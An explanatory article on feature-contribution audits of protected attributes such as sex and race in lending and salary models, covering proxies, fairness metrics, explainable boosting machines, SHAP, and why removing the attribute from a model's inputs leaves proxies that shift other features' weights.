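# Feature-contribution audits of protected attributes, and the limits of removing the attribute from a model's inputs

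## Protected attributes, proxies and fairness metrics

A feature-contribution audit of a protected attribute estimates how much a characteristic such as sex or race raises or lowers a model's predictions about people. Banks use such predictive models to decide on loans, and employers use them to sort applicants or set pay. The model learns from a table of past cases. Each row is a person, each column is a feature of that person (years of experience, postal code, sex), and one more column, the target, records the outcome to predict. Training searches for the rule that best predicts the target from the features.

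An auditor usually wants to know whether the model uses sex or race, and whether deleting that column would stop it. The auditor can't answer either question from the list of inputs alone, mostly because "use" has several meanings, and a model can use an attribute in one sense without using it in the others.

A protected attribute is a characteristic for which law or policy restricts different treatment, and the list varies by statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law on job discrimination, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*). Characteristics not listed mostly get no protection. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned that most such statutes do not cover a system that sorts people into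 newly invented classes unrelated to any listed characteristic, however unfair the sorting. Contribution audits have the same limit, because the auditor has to name an attribute before measuring its contribution.

### Three meanings of "use"

A model uses sex directly when its input data has a column for sex and changing only that entry can change the prediction. A firm can quickly end this direct use by deleting the column and retraining the model.

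Deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs does not stop the model from reconstructing it from the remaining features. Many features in a person's record are correlated with sex or race, and a model will learn to use those correlations whenever they help predict the target. Such features are called proxies. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note that a proxy can be a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, or a combination of features, such as a browsing history. They measure the strength of a dataset's proxies by training a second model to predict the attribute from all the other features.

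When a model's other inputs predict a protected attribute nearly perfectly, the attribute has a redundant encoding, so deleting its column does not remove the information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes this in a catalog of discriminatory practices, separately from blatant discrimination, in which somebody explicitly tests for group membership and gives members a worse outcome. With a redundant encoding, a practically equivalent test replaces the explicit one. For example, deleting the fields for a user's sex and for whom the user wants to meet from a social network profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had already found a way to predict it from the preferences of his male friends. A redundant encoding can have an effect even if nobody knows it exists. Redlining, the practice of refusing financial services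 to whole neighborhoods because of who lives there, used the same mechanism before machine learning, with address as a proxy for race.

People also say that a model uses race when its outputs differ between racial groups. Such unequal outcomes can occur without direct use or reconstruction of race. In a case adapted from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, and people with an immigrant background live further from work on average. A model that predicts lateness from travel distance will then rate them lower as a group, even if distance matters equally for everybody and isn't a proxy for anything else. Direct use can also make outcomes more equal. Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

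Reconstruction of a protected attribute is hard to tell apart from an ordinary difference in a feature, because the same column can carry both. Part of the weight that a model puts on travel distance may reflect how distance affects punctuality, and part may reflect whatever else goes along with an immigrant background in the company's records. The model combines the two in a single weight, which causes much of the difficulty in auditing.

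### Fairness through unawareness

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs is called fairness through unawareness. It takes little effort, ends direct use of the attribute, and is easy to document. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* lists applications that include credit scoring under fair lending rules and reports that show a regulator which attributes a firm has excluded. The same page calls it the most basic fairness intervention and warns that finding every proxy is practically impossible when the data have many columns.

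Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call removing the protected attribute ineffective because of redundant encodings, meaning that other features can still predict the attribute. They seem right that removal doesn't guarantee fairness, but how much of the attribute's influence remains in a particular model depends on how the remaining features correlate with the attribute and with the target.

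Whether a model uses proxies for a protected attribute also depends on what its target contains. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applications. It was trained on admission files from earlier years, when people had done the selecting. The program discriminated against women and against applicants with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had done so. When the target includes a penalty for being a woman, any feature that correlates with sex helps predict the target, and training can lead the model to use that feature.

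A firm that leaves sex out of its model's inputs still needs a record of it to compare outcomes between men and women. Never collecting a protected attribute, or deleting it, makes the model harder to audit without making it any fairer.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law draws a related distinction. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Under Title VII, the attribute need only be "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if there were other motives, and an employer cannot use business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination.

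Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face falls harder on one group. If a worker shows this, the employer must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, and can still lose by refusing a suitable alternative. The worker does not have to prove intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971; text on Justia), a lower court had upheld a power company's diploma and test requirements because it saw no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act also requires employers to remove unnecessary barriers that work against a racial group.

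Direct use is the natural evidence for a claim of disparate treatment, and unequal outcomes are where a claim of disparate impact begins. Reconstruction fits neither very well. Nobody put race into the model and nobody need have intended anything, yet part of the model's behavior traces back to race. Disparate impact has been the more promising route for such cases, and during 2026 federal agencies largely closed it on their side:

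- In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, issued a final rule under which it will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).
- On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the employment commission's reading of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions is unconstitutional. The Justice Department explained that guidelines holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their likely intent, had pressed them into discriminating by race.
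- In August the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement of such claims, as reported by Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The June opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The lending rule is being challenged in court. A press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), announced a suit on October 29 and stressed that disparate-impact liability applies only to practices without a legitimate business justification. For now, though, federal agencies are less likely than a year ago to act on a US audit that finds only unequal outcomes, so it matters more to identify what inside the model produces them.

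### Three fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's outputs or errors between groups. In the definitions below, $s$ is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, $y$ is the true outcome (1 if a borrower repays, 0 if not), and $\hat{y}$ is the model's decision. Each definition is an equality, and the metric measures how far the model is from satisfying it.

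**Demographic parity** requires the same rate of favorable decisions in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0) = \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1)$$

Demographic parity compares acceptance rates between groups and ignores the true outcome. A bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy it, provided the acceptance rates matched. Ceccon and colleagues report that 31% of men and 11% of women earn above $50,000 in Adult, a widely used income dataset, so a model that identified every high earner correctly would violate demographic parity by 20 percentage points. A looser variant, modeled on the "80% rule" in the legal literature, is violated when the lower acceptance rate is at most four fifths of the higher.

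**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a replacement, makes the comparison only among people with the same true outcome:

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 0, y) = \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid s = 1, y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Among people who would repay, both groups then have the same chance of a loan, and the same holds among people who would default. Equal opportunity is the weaker version that requires this only at $y = 1$. A model that predicts $y$ perfectly always satisfies equalized odds. But equalized odds does not account for how $y$ was produced. If police make more arrests in poor neighborhoods, a model that predicts arrests can satisfy the formula and still reproduce the policing pattern. Hardt and colleagues propose a correction that adjusts finished scores and can involve a different threshold for each group. Title VII forbids employers to use different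 cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, so the correction is not available everywhere.

**Calibration within groups** applies to models that output a probability, or score, $r$. Among people who receive the score $v$, a fraction $v$ should have the outcome, in each group separately:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid r = v, s = 0) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid r = v, s = 1) = v$$

A model's scores can be equally well calibrated for two groups even though its error rates differ between them. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of rearrest. Its critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and its defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

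Both sides could be right, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved. The argument is short. Let $p$ be the share of a group that has the outcome (its base rate), $a$ the average score of those who have it and $b$ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $p$, so $pa + (1-p)b = p$, which rearranges to

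$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

as long as $a$ is below 1. Now ask for balanced errors as well, meaning that both groups have the same $a$ and the same $b$. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so the base rates have to be equal too. The only escape is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is perfect prediction. In Adult the left-hand side is about 0.45 for men and 0.13 for women, and no imperfect model can be both calibrated and balanced there. The rules in this proof never see which group a person belongs to, so unawareness offers no way around it.

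Hardt and colleagues call metrics of this sort oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, not on the features or the model's inner workings. They can therefore be used when a vendor keeps its formula secret, but what they can establish is limited. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causal structures, which most people would judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can separate them. A metric can detect unequal outcomes, but it cannot show whether they result from the model using the protected attribute directly or reconstructing it from other inputs. A contribution audit examines the parts of the model itself. Hardt and colleagues deliberately avoided this because, in their view, going beyond oblivious tests essentially requires subjective interpretation or assumptions about particular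 features. This concern is fair, and it applies to contribution audits.

### A salary example

An invented case, in which the truth is known, makes it possible to check what an audit recovers. A firm trains a model to propose salaries, using its own past pay as the target. In thousands of dollars, past pay followed the rule

$$y = \text{constant} + 2x - 3s + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is years of experience and $s = 1$ marks the protected group, which makes up half the population. Each year of experience was worth 2,000 dollars. Members of the protected group earned 3,000 dollars less than colleagues with the same experience. The noise averages zero and has nothing to do with either $x$ or $s$.

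Experience also differs between the groups. Its mean is 5 years when $s = 0$ and 4 years when $s = 1$, with a variance of 1 within each group. The two distributions overlap heavily, so experience is a weak proxy for $s$. An employee with four and a half years is equally likely to be in either group, but one with seven years probably has $s = 0$.

The metrics above were written for yes-or-no outcomes, but salaries are amounts. The simplest comparison for salaries is the group gap, the difference in average prediction between the two groups. Equalized odds and calibration can also be applied to salaries, but both judge predictions against the target, which here is past pay. A model that reproduced past pay exactly would satisfy both and still repeat the 3,000-dollar shortfall for everyone in the protected group.

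The firm can choose between two models trained on the same pay records. The aware model takes experience and group membership as inputs, and the unaware model takes only experience.

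## How contribution scores and shape plots are computed and read

The aware model has a column for group membership, so an auditor can measure how much that column adds to or subtracts from each proposed salary. This is easiest when the model is itself a sum. A generalized additive model (GAM) computes a separate number from each feature and adds the numbers up:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

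Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the prediction, and the intercept $\beta_0$ is a constant included in every prediction. The function $f_j$ is the shape function of feature $j$, and its value for a person is the feature's contribution to that person's prediction. The last sum contains pair terms, which let the effect of one feature vary with another. In a model of drug doses, for example, a sex × weight term would let the difference between men and women change with body weight.

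The link function $g$ puts the prediction on a scale where contributions can sensibly be added. For salaries, it leaves the prediction unchanged, and contributions are in dollars. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is usually the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the sum can be any number while the probability $p$ stays between 0 and 1. A contribution of 0.7 on this scale roughly doubles anyone's odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. It raises 50% to 67%, but 5% only to just under 10%.

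### How an explainable boosting machine learns its shape functions

Older GAMs mostly use smooth curves as shape functions. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds them from thousands of tiny decision trees, each of which looks at a single feature. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of an open-source library that includes the method, describes a training procedure that takes the features in turn and changes the model very little at each step:

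1. Set the intercept to the average of the target and every shape function to zero.
2. Take one feature and fit a small tree to the residuals, meaning the part of the target that the model does not yet predict. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's shape function.
3. Recompute the residuals, go on to the next feature, and keep cycling through all of them.
4. Stop when predictions on held-out data no longer improve, then fit pair terms to what is left.

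With the library's default settings, each tree has two leaves, so it splits the feature's range at one point and assigns a number to each side. Summing all the trees for one feature gives a step function, which the software stores as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per term and adds them.

In the salary example, average pay differs between the groups by 5,000 dollars, of which 3,000 comes from the penalty and 2,000 from the protected group having one year less experience. The first tree on $s$ fits the whole gap, 2,500 dollars above the average for one group and 2,500 below it for the other, but the software adds only 4% of that. The next tree, on $x$, starts to account for experience, which leaves a smaller gap for later trees on $s$. Further rounds correct any of the experience effect that the early trees wrongly attributed to $s$. With enough data,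 the shape functions settle at 2,000 dollars per year of experience and 3,000 dollars between the groups. The plot for $s$ therefore compares employees with equal experience, unlike a table of average pay by group.

The order of the steps can affect the result. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* notes that since February 2024 the default procedure has also included greedy steps, which pick the most useful feature instead of the next in line. It adds that this may change the plots. GAMs trained in different ways on the same data can produce different results for race, so the software version and settings belong in the audit's records.

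### Why the functions are centered

Adding 10 to every value of $f_s$ and subtracting 10 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine a shape function's vertical position, so the software must set it by convention. The usual convention, described in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), is to make each shape function average zero over the training data. The intercept then equals the average of the target.

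Half of the firm's employees belong to the protected group, so centering splits the 3,000-dollar gap evenly:

$$f_s(s) = -3\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad f_x(x) = 2(x - 4.5)$$

Group membership contributes +1.5 when $s = 0$ and −1.5 when $s = 1$. An employee in the protected group with six years of experience gets the average salary, plus 3 for experience, minus 1.5 for group membership.

Zero on the plot is the average of this dataset and moves when the mix of people changes, so the +1.5 does not mean that the firm pays the other group a bonus. If only a tenth of the employees were in the protected group, the same penalty would appear as +0.3 and −2.7. The gap between the two values would still be 3, so an auditor should look at the gaps between categories before the individual values.

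Regression tables often instead set one category, the reference level, to zero and report the others as differences from it. An auditor can convert an EBM plot to this form by subtracting the reference level's value from every category's value.

### Reading the plot for a category such as race

The shape function for race is a row of bars or steps, one per category. If the bar for one group is at +0.2 in a model of rearrest, the model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of rearrest for every member of that group, relative to the average defendant in the data and before any pair terms. The auditor has to know which outcome counts as "yes", because a positive bar is unfavorable to the group in a model of rearrest but favorable in a model of high income.

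Error bars show how much the function would vary with different training data. By default, InterpretML trains 16 copies of the model on different random samples of the data, and the bars are the standard deviation across the copies. Fang and colleagues say the usual resampling approach requires a lot of computation and has only a heuristic justification. They instead average the trees rather than summing them, and prove that the resulting shape function estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, which gives a proper confidence interval for each one. The proof does not cover the standard EBM, whose error bars remain a rough guide.

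An error bar also describes the uncertainty of one category's height, while an audit usually concerns the gap between two categories. When there are only two categories, centering means that a copy that places one group lower must place the other higher, so the standard deviation of the gap is the sum of the two bars. InterpretML keeps the values from every copy, so an auditor can compute the gap in each one and report the spread.

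A bar for a very small group may describe several small groups pooled together, because current InterpretML defaults merge categories with fewer than 10 people. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants among the 6,172 in the COMPAS data. The study used 70% of the data for training, which would leave about eight Native American defendants in the training set, below that threshold.

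### The global contribution score

A shape plot has one value per category. To rank features, auditors reduce it to a single number, the average absolute contribution over the $n$ people in a dataset:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f_j(x_{ij}) \right|$$

where $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s value for feature $j$. In the aware salary model, group membership contributes either +1.5 or −1.5, so its score is exactly 1.5. Experience contributes $2(x-4.5)$, and its average absolute value is about 1.79 if experience follows a normal distribution within each group. Experience ranks higher, but not by much.

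InterpretML's *Group Importances* gives the scores of an EBM trained on the Adult income data. Age scores 0.85, relationship status 0.69, gender 0.31 and race 0.058, all in log-odds. For an attribute with two categories, an auditor can recover the gap from the score. If a share $p$ of the people belong to one category and the gap is $d$, centering gives

$$I = 2p(1-p)\,|d|$$

Chang and colleagues report that Adult has 21,790 men and 10,771 women, so a score of 0.31 corresponds to a gap of about 0.71 in log-odds between the two groups. With everything else in the model equal and pair terms ignored, the predicted odds of a high income are about twice as high for one group as for the other. The score looks modest on a bar chart for an effect of that size.

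### Shapley values for models that are not additive

Many models in use, such as large ensembles of deep trees, have no shape functions to plot. SHAP, a widely used method, instead splits each finished prediction among the features with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. The calculation for one person goes as follows:

1. Start from a baseline, usually the average prediction over a sample of people.
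2. Put the features in some order and switch them, one at a time, from unknown to the person's actual value. For the features still unknown, average the prediction over values drawn from other people.
3. Record how much the prediction changes when $s$ becomes known.
4. Do this for every possible order and average the changes.

As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, write it, with $v(S)$ for the average prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known and $D$ for the set of all features,

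$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical for models in general. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives a fast exact algorithm for models built from trees.

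A second invented model proposes 50,000 dollars for junior employees and 60,000 for senior ones, except that seniors in the protected group get 54,000. The groups are equally large and half of each is senior, so the average proposal is 53,500 dollars. For a senior in the protected group, if $s$ becomes known first, the average falls to 52,000, a change of −1,500. If seniority becomes known first, the average rises to 57,000, and adding $s$ then lowers it to 54,000, a change of −3,000. The SHAP value of $s$ for this employee is the average of the two changes, −2,250 dollars.

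An EBM could represent the same model exactly, using one shape function for $s$, another for seniority, and a pair term. The table compares the numbers (in thousands of dollars) for all four kinds of employee.

| Employee | Proposed salary | SHAP value of s | Shape function of s | Pair term s × seniority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, s = 0 | 50 | +0.75 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Senior, s = 0 | 60 | +2.25 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
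| Junior, s = 1 | 50 | −0.75 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Senior, s = 1 | 54 | −2.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The SHAP value is the shape function plus half of the pair term, because the rule divides a joint effect equally between the two features. Two people in the same group can therefore have different SHAP values for $s$, while a shape function assigns everyone in a category the same number. Because of this division, a junior in the protected group has a SHAP value of −0.75 even though changing only $s$ would not change a junior's salary. A nonzero SHAP value for $s$ therefore does not prove that changing $s$ would change that person's prediction.

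A feature's global SHAP score is its average absolute SHAP value over the dataset, which is 1.5 for $s$ in the table. The aware salary model has no pair term, so adding $s$ changes the prediction by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. If the missing values are drawn from the data independently of the known ones, the SHAP values equal the centered shape functions, and the scores are again 1.5 and 1.79. The conditional version of the Shapley value fills in missing features according to their correlation with the known ones, and can give different results.

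SHAP values depend on the baseline as much as a plot depends on its centering. Some implementations compare each person with a made-up record whose features are all zero. Chen and colleagues apply this to a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. For the same man and the same model, gender contributes 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1. Using the data's average as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, at least for linear models.

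### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is older and simpler. *The most important features in generalized additive models* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average increase in a model's error after shuffling a feature's values. The auditor measures the model's error on a test set, shuffles the column for $s$ so that each person gets somebody else's entry, measures the error again without retraining the model, and subtracts the first error from the second. Averaging over a few shuffles reduces the noise.

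In the aware salary model, shuffling $s$ gives half of the employees the wrong group and moves each of their predictions by 3,000 dollars. The average squared error rises by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3^2 = 4.5$. Shuffling experience raises it by 10. Experience therefore appears more than twice as important as group membership. Their contribution scores were close, at 1.79 and 1.5, but squaring the errors gives more weight to large changes.

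A shape function or a SHAP value describes the model's output, whereas permutation importance measures how much a feature helps the model match the recorded target. Suppose the auditor tests the aware model against salaries corrected to remove the penalty. Shuffling $s$ then makes the predictions neither better nor worse on average, because $s$ has no relation to the corrected salaries at equal experience. Its permutation importance is zero, yet the model still predicts 3,000 dollars less for every member of the protected group. This is a serious defect in a discrimination audit, so permutation importance seems a poor choice as the only measure.

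Shuffling also creates combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur in real records. Chang and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch, who found that importance measures based on shuffling are particularly misleading when the features depend strongly on each other.

### Four ways to misread the numbers

A contribution score is an average, so it can be close to zero even when the effect on a small group is large. If three firms each penalize every member of the protected group by 3,000 dollars, the score of $s$ is 1.5 where the group is half of the staff, 0.54 where it is a tenth, and 0.06 where it is a hundredth. In the COMPAS data, a difference of one log-odds unit between the 31 Asian defendants and everybody else would by itself give race a score of only about 0.01.

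InterpretML can also score a feature by its range, the difference between the highest and lowest points of its shape function. The range ignores how many people are affected, so it would be 3 in all three firms. The two scores can differ widely. In a model trained on a diabetes dataset, body mass index has an average contribution of 17 but a range of 99. However, a noisy estimate for a handful of people can determine the range, so it needs error bars.

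An absolute score also hides direction. A firm that paid members of the protected group 3,000 dollars more would get the same score of 1.5 as one that paid them 3,000 less. Dropping the absolute value doesn't help, because every shape function is centered, so its signed average over the whole dataset is zero. The auditor has to average the signed contributions within each group or look at the plot. For SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues replace the usual bar chart with a summary plot that has one dot per person. For a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people, the plot showed that the model gives men a higher risk than women and that some features with low average scores matter a great deal for a few individuals.

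Part of an attribute's effect can be in a pair term, which a ranking of single features will miss. In the model of junior and senior salaries, the shape function for $s$ has a gap of 3,000 dollars, but the difference is 6,000 dollars for seniors and zero for juniors. The shape function gives the right amounts only when added to the pair term. If a model instead deducted 3,000 dollars from the protected group's juniors and added 3,000 dollars for its seniors, the plot for $s$ would be flat, given equal numbers of juniors and seniors.

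The Adult model has two pair terms that include race: age × race, with a score of 0.028, and work class × race, with 0.014. Together their scores add up to nearly three quarters of the 0.058 for race alone. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues separated the joint effect of sex and age and found that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at age 60, which the overall ranking of features cannot show.

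Pair terms reintroduce the ambiguity that centering removes for single features. The junior and senior model could be written with a flat function for $s$ and a single entry of −6 in the pair table without changing any salary. A firm could then show an auditor a plot on which group membership appears to have no effect. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposed an algorithm that removes this ambiguity. It subtracts the average of each row and column from the pair table and adds it to the shape functions, until every row and column averages zero. The pair table then contains only the effect that cannot be attributed to either feature alone. Applied to the flat version, the algorithm restores the ±1.5 for $s$.

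The averages depend on how many people fall into each cell, so purification needs a stated data distribution. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models to imitate the COMPAS risk score and purified them with several distributions. The choice of distribution changed the size of the single-feature effects and occasionally their sign.

Several weak features can matter a great deal together. The group importance that Bosschieter and colleagues define for GAMs adds up the contributions of all features in a group $G$ for each person before taking the absolute value:

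$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big| \sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij}) \Big|$$

The joint score for a group of features can never exceed the sum of their single scores, and it falls below that sum when their contributions offset each other. In the aware salary model, the joint score for experience and group membership is about 2.70, while their single scores sum to 3.29. The joint score can be computed without retraining the model, and the auditor can choose the groups afterwards. In the Adult model, a group made up of marital status, relationship, race, gender and native country has a score of 1.28, well above that of age, the highest-scoring single feature.

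Group importance helps most when features are correlated. When Bosschieter and colleagues gave an EBM two identical copies of a feature, it split the effect evenly, so each copy appeared half as important as the original. Real data showed a similar pattern. In a study of depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents, life events and trauma were the highest-scoring group of features, though only five features in the group were among the top 20. In a model trained on data from 105,336 patients to predict death within 90 days of a hip replacement, neighborhood characteristics such as income, education and internet access scored about eight times as high as race. That ratio is not evidence that race hardly matters, because neighborhood characteristics may themselves carry information about race.

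A group of features can have a low score even when each feature has a strong effect. In a simulation, two correlated features pushed predictions in opposite directions, and the group scored lower than either feature alone because their contributions canceled for most people. A high group score also does not mean that a model trained without the group would be much less accurate. In the study of adolescents, an EBM trained on the top three groups of features was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, although the other six had sizable scores in the full model.

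### What an audit report should state

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed the methods that divide a prediction among features and concluded that none is free of assumptions. They cite an experiment with six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A bare score for race or sex is therefore close to meaningless without some account of how the auditor obtained it. At a minimum, that account should cover five things:

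- The baseline, whether it is the average person, a reference category or an artificial record of zeros. For SHAP this includes how the method fills in missing features.
- The data sample behind the averages, with the number of people in each category. Scores computed on last year's applicants may not hold for this year's.
- The units (dollars, log-odds or an increase in squared error) and, for a yes-or-no outcome, which answer counts as "yes".
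- Uncertainty, preferably for the gap between groups and not just for each bar, along with the method of estimating it.
- Every pair term that includes the attribute, with its own score, and whether the software purified the pair terms and with what data distribution.

For the aware salary model, an auditor could report that membership in the protected group lowers the proposed salary by 3,000 dollars compared with a colleague outside the group who has equal experience, or by 1,500 dollars compared with the average over the training data, where half the employees belong to the group. The auditor would also report how much the 3,000-dollar gap varies across copies of the model trained on resampled data, and note that the model has no pair terms.

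## What happens to the other features when the protected column is dropped

If the firm deletes the column for group membership, $s$, and retrains, the records of past pay still contain the 3,000-dollar penalty, and the new model's weight on experience includes part of it. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias and have an exact formula for it in linear models.

### The formula for a linear model

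Suppose the target follows

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_x x + \beta_s s + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $x$ and $s$. A least-squares fit of $y$ on $x$ alone has the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Inserting the rule for $y$ splits the covariance into two parts, since the noise contributes nothing:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \beta_x\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \beta_s\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)$$

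Dividing by the variance of $x$ gives the slope of the unaware model:

$$\hat\beta_x = \beta_x + \beta_s\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The fraction is a regression slope, the amount by which one more year of experience changes the best linear estimate of $s$. The unaware model in effect estimates group membership from experience and applies the penalty in proportion to that estimate.

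In the salary example, experience has a variance of 1 within each group, and the difference between the group averages adds 0.25, so $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1.25$. The covariance of $x$ and $s$ is −0.25, so each additional year of experience lowers the estimate of $s$ by $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. With a penalty of −3, the slope on experience rises by 0.6, from 2 to 2.6.

Collecting more records doesn't remove the shift, because the covariance and the variance are properties of the workforce. A larger sample makes the estimates of both more precise, which only brings the estimated slope closer to 2.6. Žliobaitė (2017) points out in *Fairness-aware machine learning* that the shift is absent only when the attribute has no effect on the target at equal $x$ ($\beta_s = 0$) or when $x$ is uncorrelated with the attribute.

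The word "bias" is slightly misleading here, because 2.6 is the right slope for somebody who only wants to predict past pay from experience. But it overstates what the firm pays for a year of experience, which is 2,000 dollars in either group. An audit of the unaware model would give experience a global contribution score of 2.33, up from 1.79 in the aware model, and the plot would not show that the increase comes from group membership.

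The aware model reproduces the group gap of −5 in past pay, while the unaware model's gap is −2.6. For linear models in general, with $\delta$ for the difference in average experience between the groups,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{unaware}} = \beta_x\,\delta + \beta_s R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $s$ that a linear regression on the remaining features explains. Here it is 0.2, so deleting the column removes four fifths of the penalty from the gap and leaves one fifth.

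Some individual results differ oddly from that average. A member of the protected group with two years of experience gets the same penalized salary as before, because the model uses short experience as a proxy for membership. A colleague outside the group with the same experience now gets that salary too, 3,000 dollars less than before. The gains go to members with long experience. A member with seven years, for example, gets 3,000 dollars more than past pay would have given.

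### The same effect in nonlinear models

The effect doesn't depend on the model being a straight line. For insurance prices, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, write the best prediction from $x$ alone as an average of the aware predictions, weighted by the probability of each group given $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \sum_{s} \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, s]\,\Pr(s \mid x)$$

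Given sufficient data and a flexible model, minimizing the error on past pay produces this average, and the training procedure does not have to calculate $\Pr(s \mid x)$.

For the salary rule, the formula becomes $2x - 3\Pr(s = 1 \mid x)$ plus a constant. If experience follows a normal distribution in each group, an employee with two years has a 92% chance of being in the protected group, and one with seven years has an 8% chance. The formula then deducts about 2,770 dollars at two years, 1,500 at four and a half, and 230 at seven. An unaware EBM would learn a curve that rises by 2,750 dollars a year at four and a half years and by about 2,200 at seven. Its group gap would again be about −2.6.

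### Adding a stronger proxy

Experience is a weak proxy, and real personnel files contain stronger ones. Suppose the firm's data also have a yes-or-no column $z$, such as past part-time work, which matches $s$ for 90% of employees in each group and is otherwise unrelated to experience. Because $z$ never affected pay, the aware model gives it a weight of zero.

Without $s$, the best linear model is about $2.25x - 2.20z$ plus a constant. The two features together explain 67% of the variation in $s$, and the gap returns to about −4.0. The model's proposed pay is now 2,200 dollars lower for people who once worked part-time, although the firm never paid anybody less for that. The contribution score of $z$ rises from 0 to 1.10.

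Adding $z$ to experience lowers the unaware model's average squared error on past pay from 1.8 to 0.74, not counting the noise. A developer who selects features by how well they predict past pay would therefore add $z$, without meaning to reconstruct group membership.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives a similar example with loans. Clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore the applicant's zip code. A model trained on their decisions without the race column gives zip code a weight that grows with its correlation with race, which introduces redlining that the clerks did not practice. In simulations with features of known correlation, dropping the protected attribute raised the SHAP influence of the feature correlated with it, and the increase was larger when the correlation was stronger.

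### How dropping the column can create a gap

Deleting the attribute made the groups' salaries more equal when it carried a penalty, but it can make them less equal when the attribute's effect favors the protected group. Suppose the firm pays for skill, and members of the protected group have a year less experience on record because of career breaks that cost them no skill. Past pay then follows $2x + 2s$. The two groups earn the same on average, and the aware model's gap is 0. Without $s$, the slope on experience falls to $2 - 2 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, and the model's proposed salaries are 1,600 dollars lower on average for the protected group.

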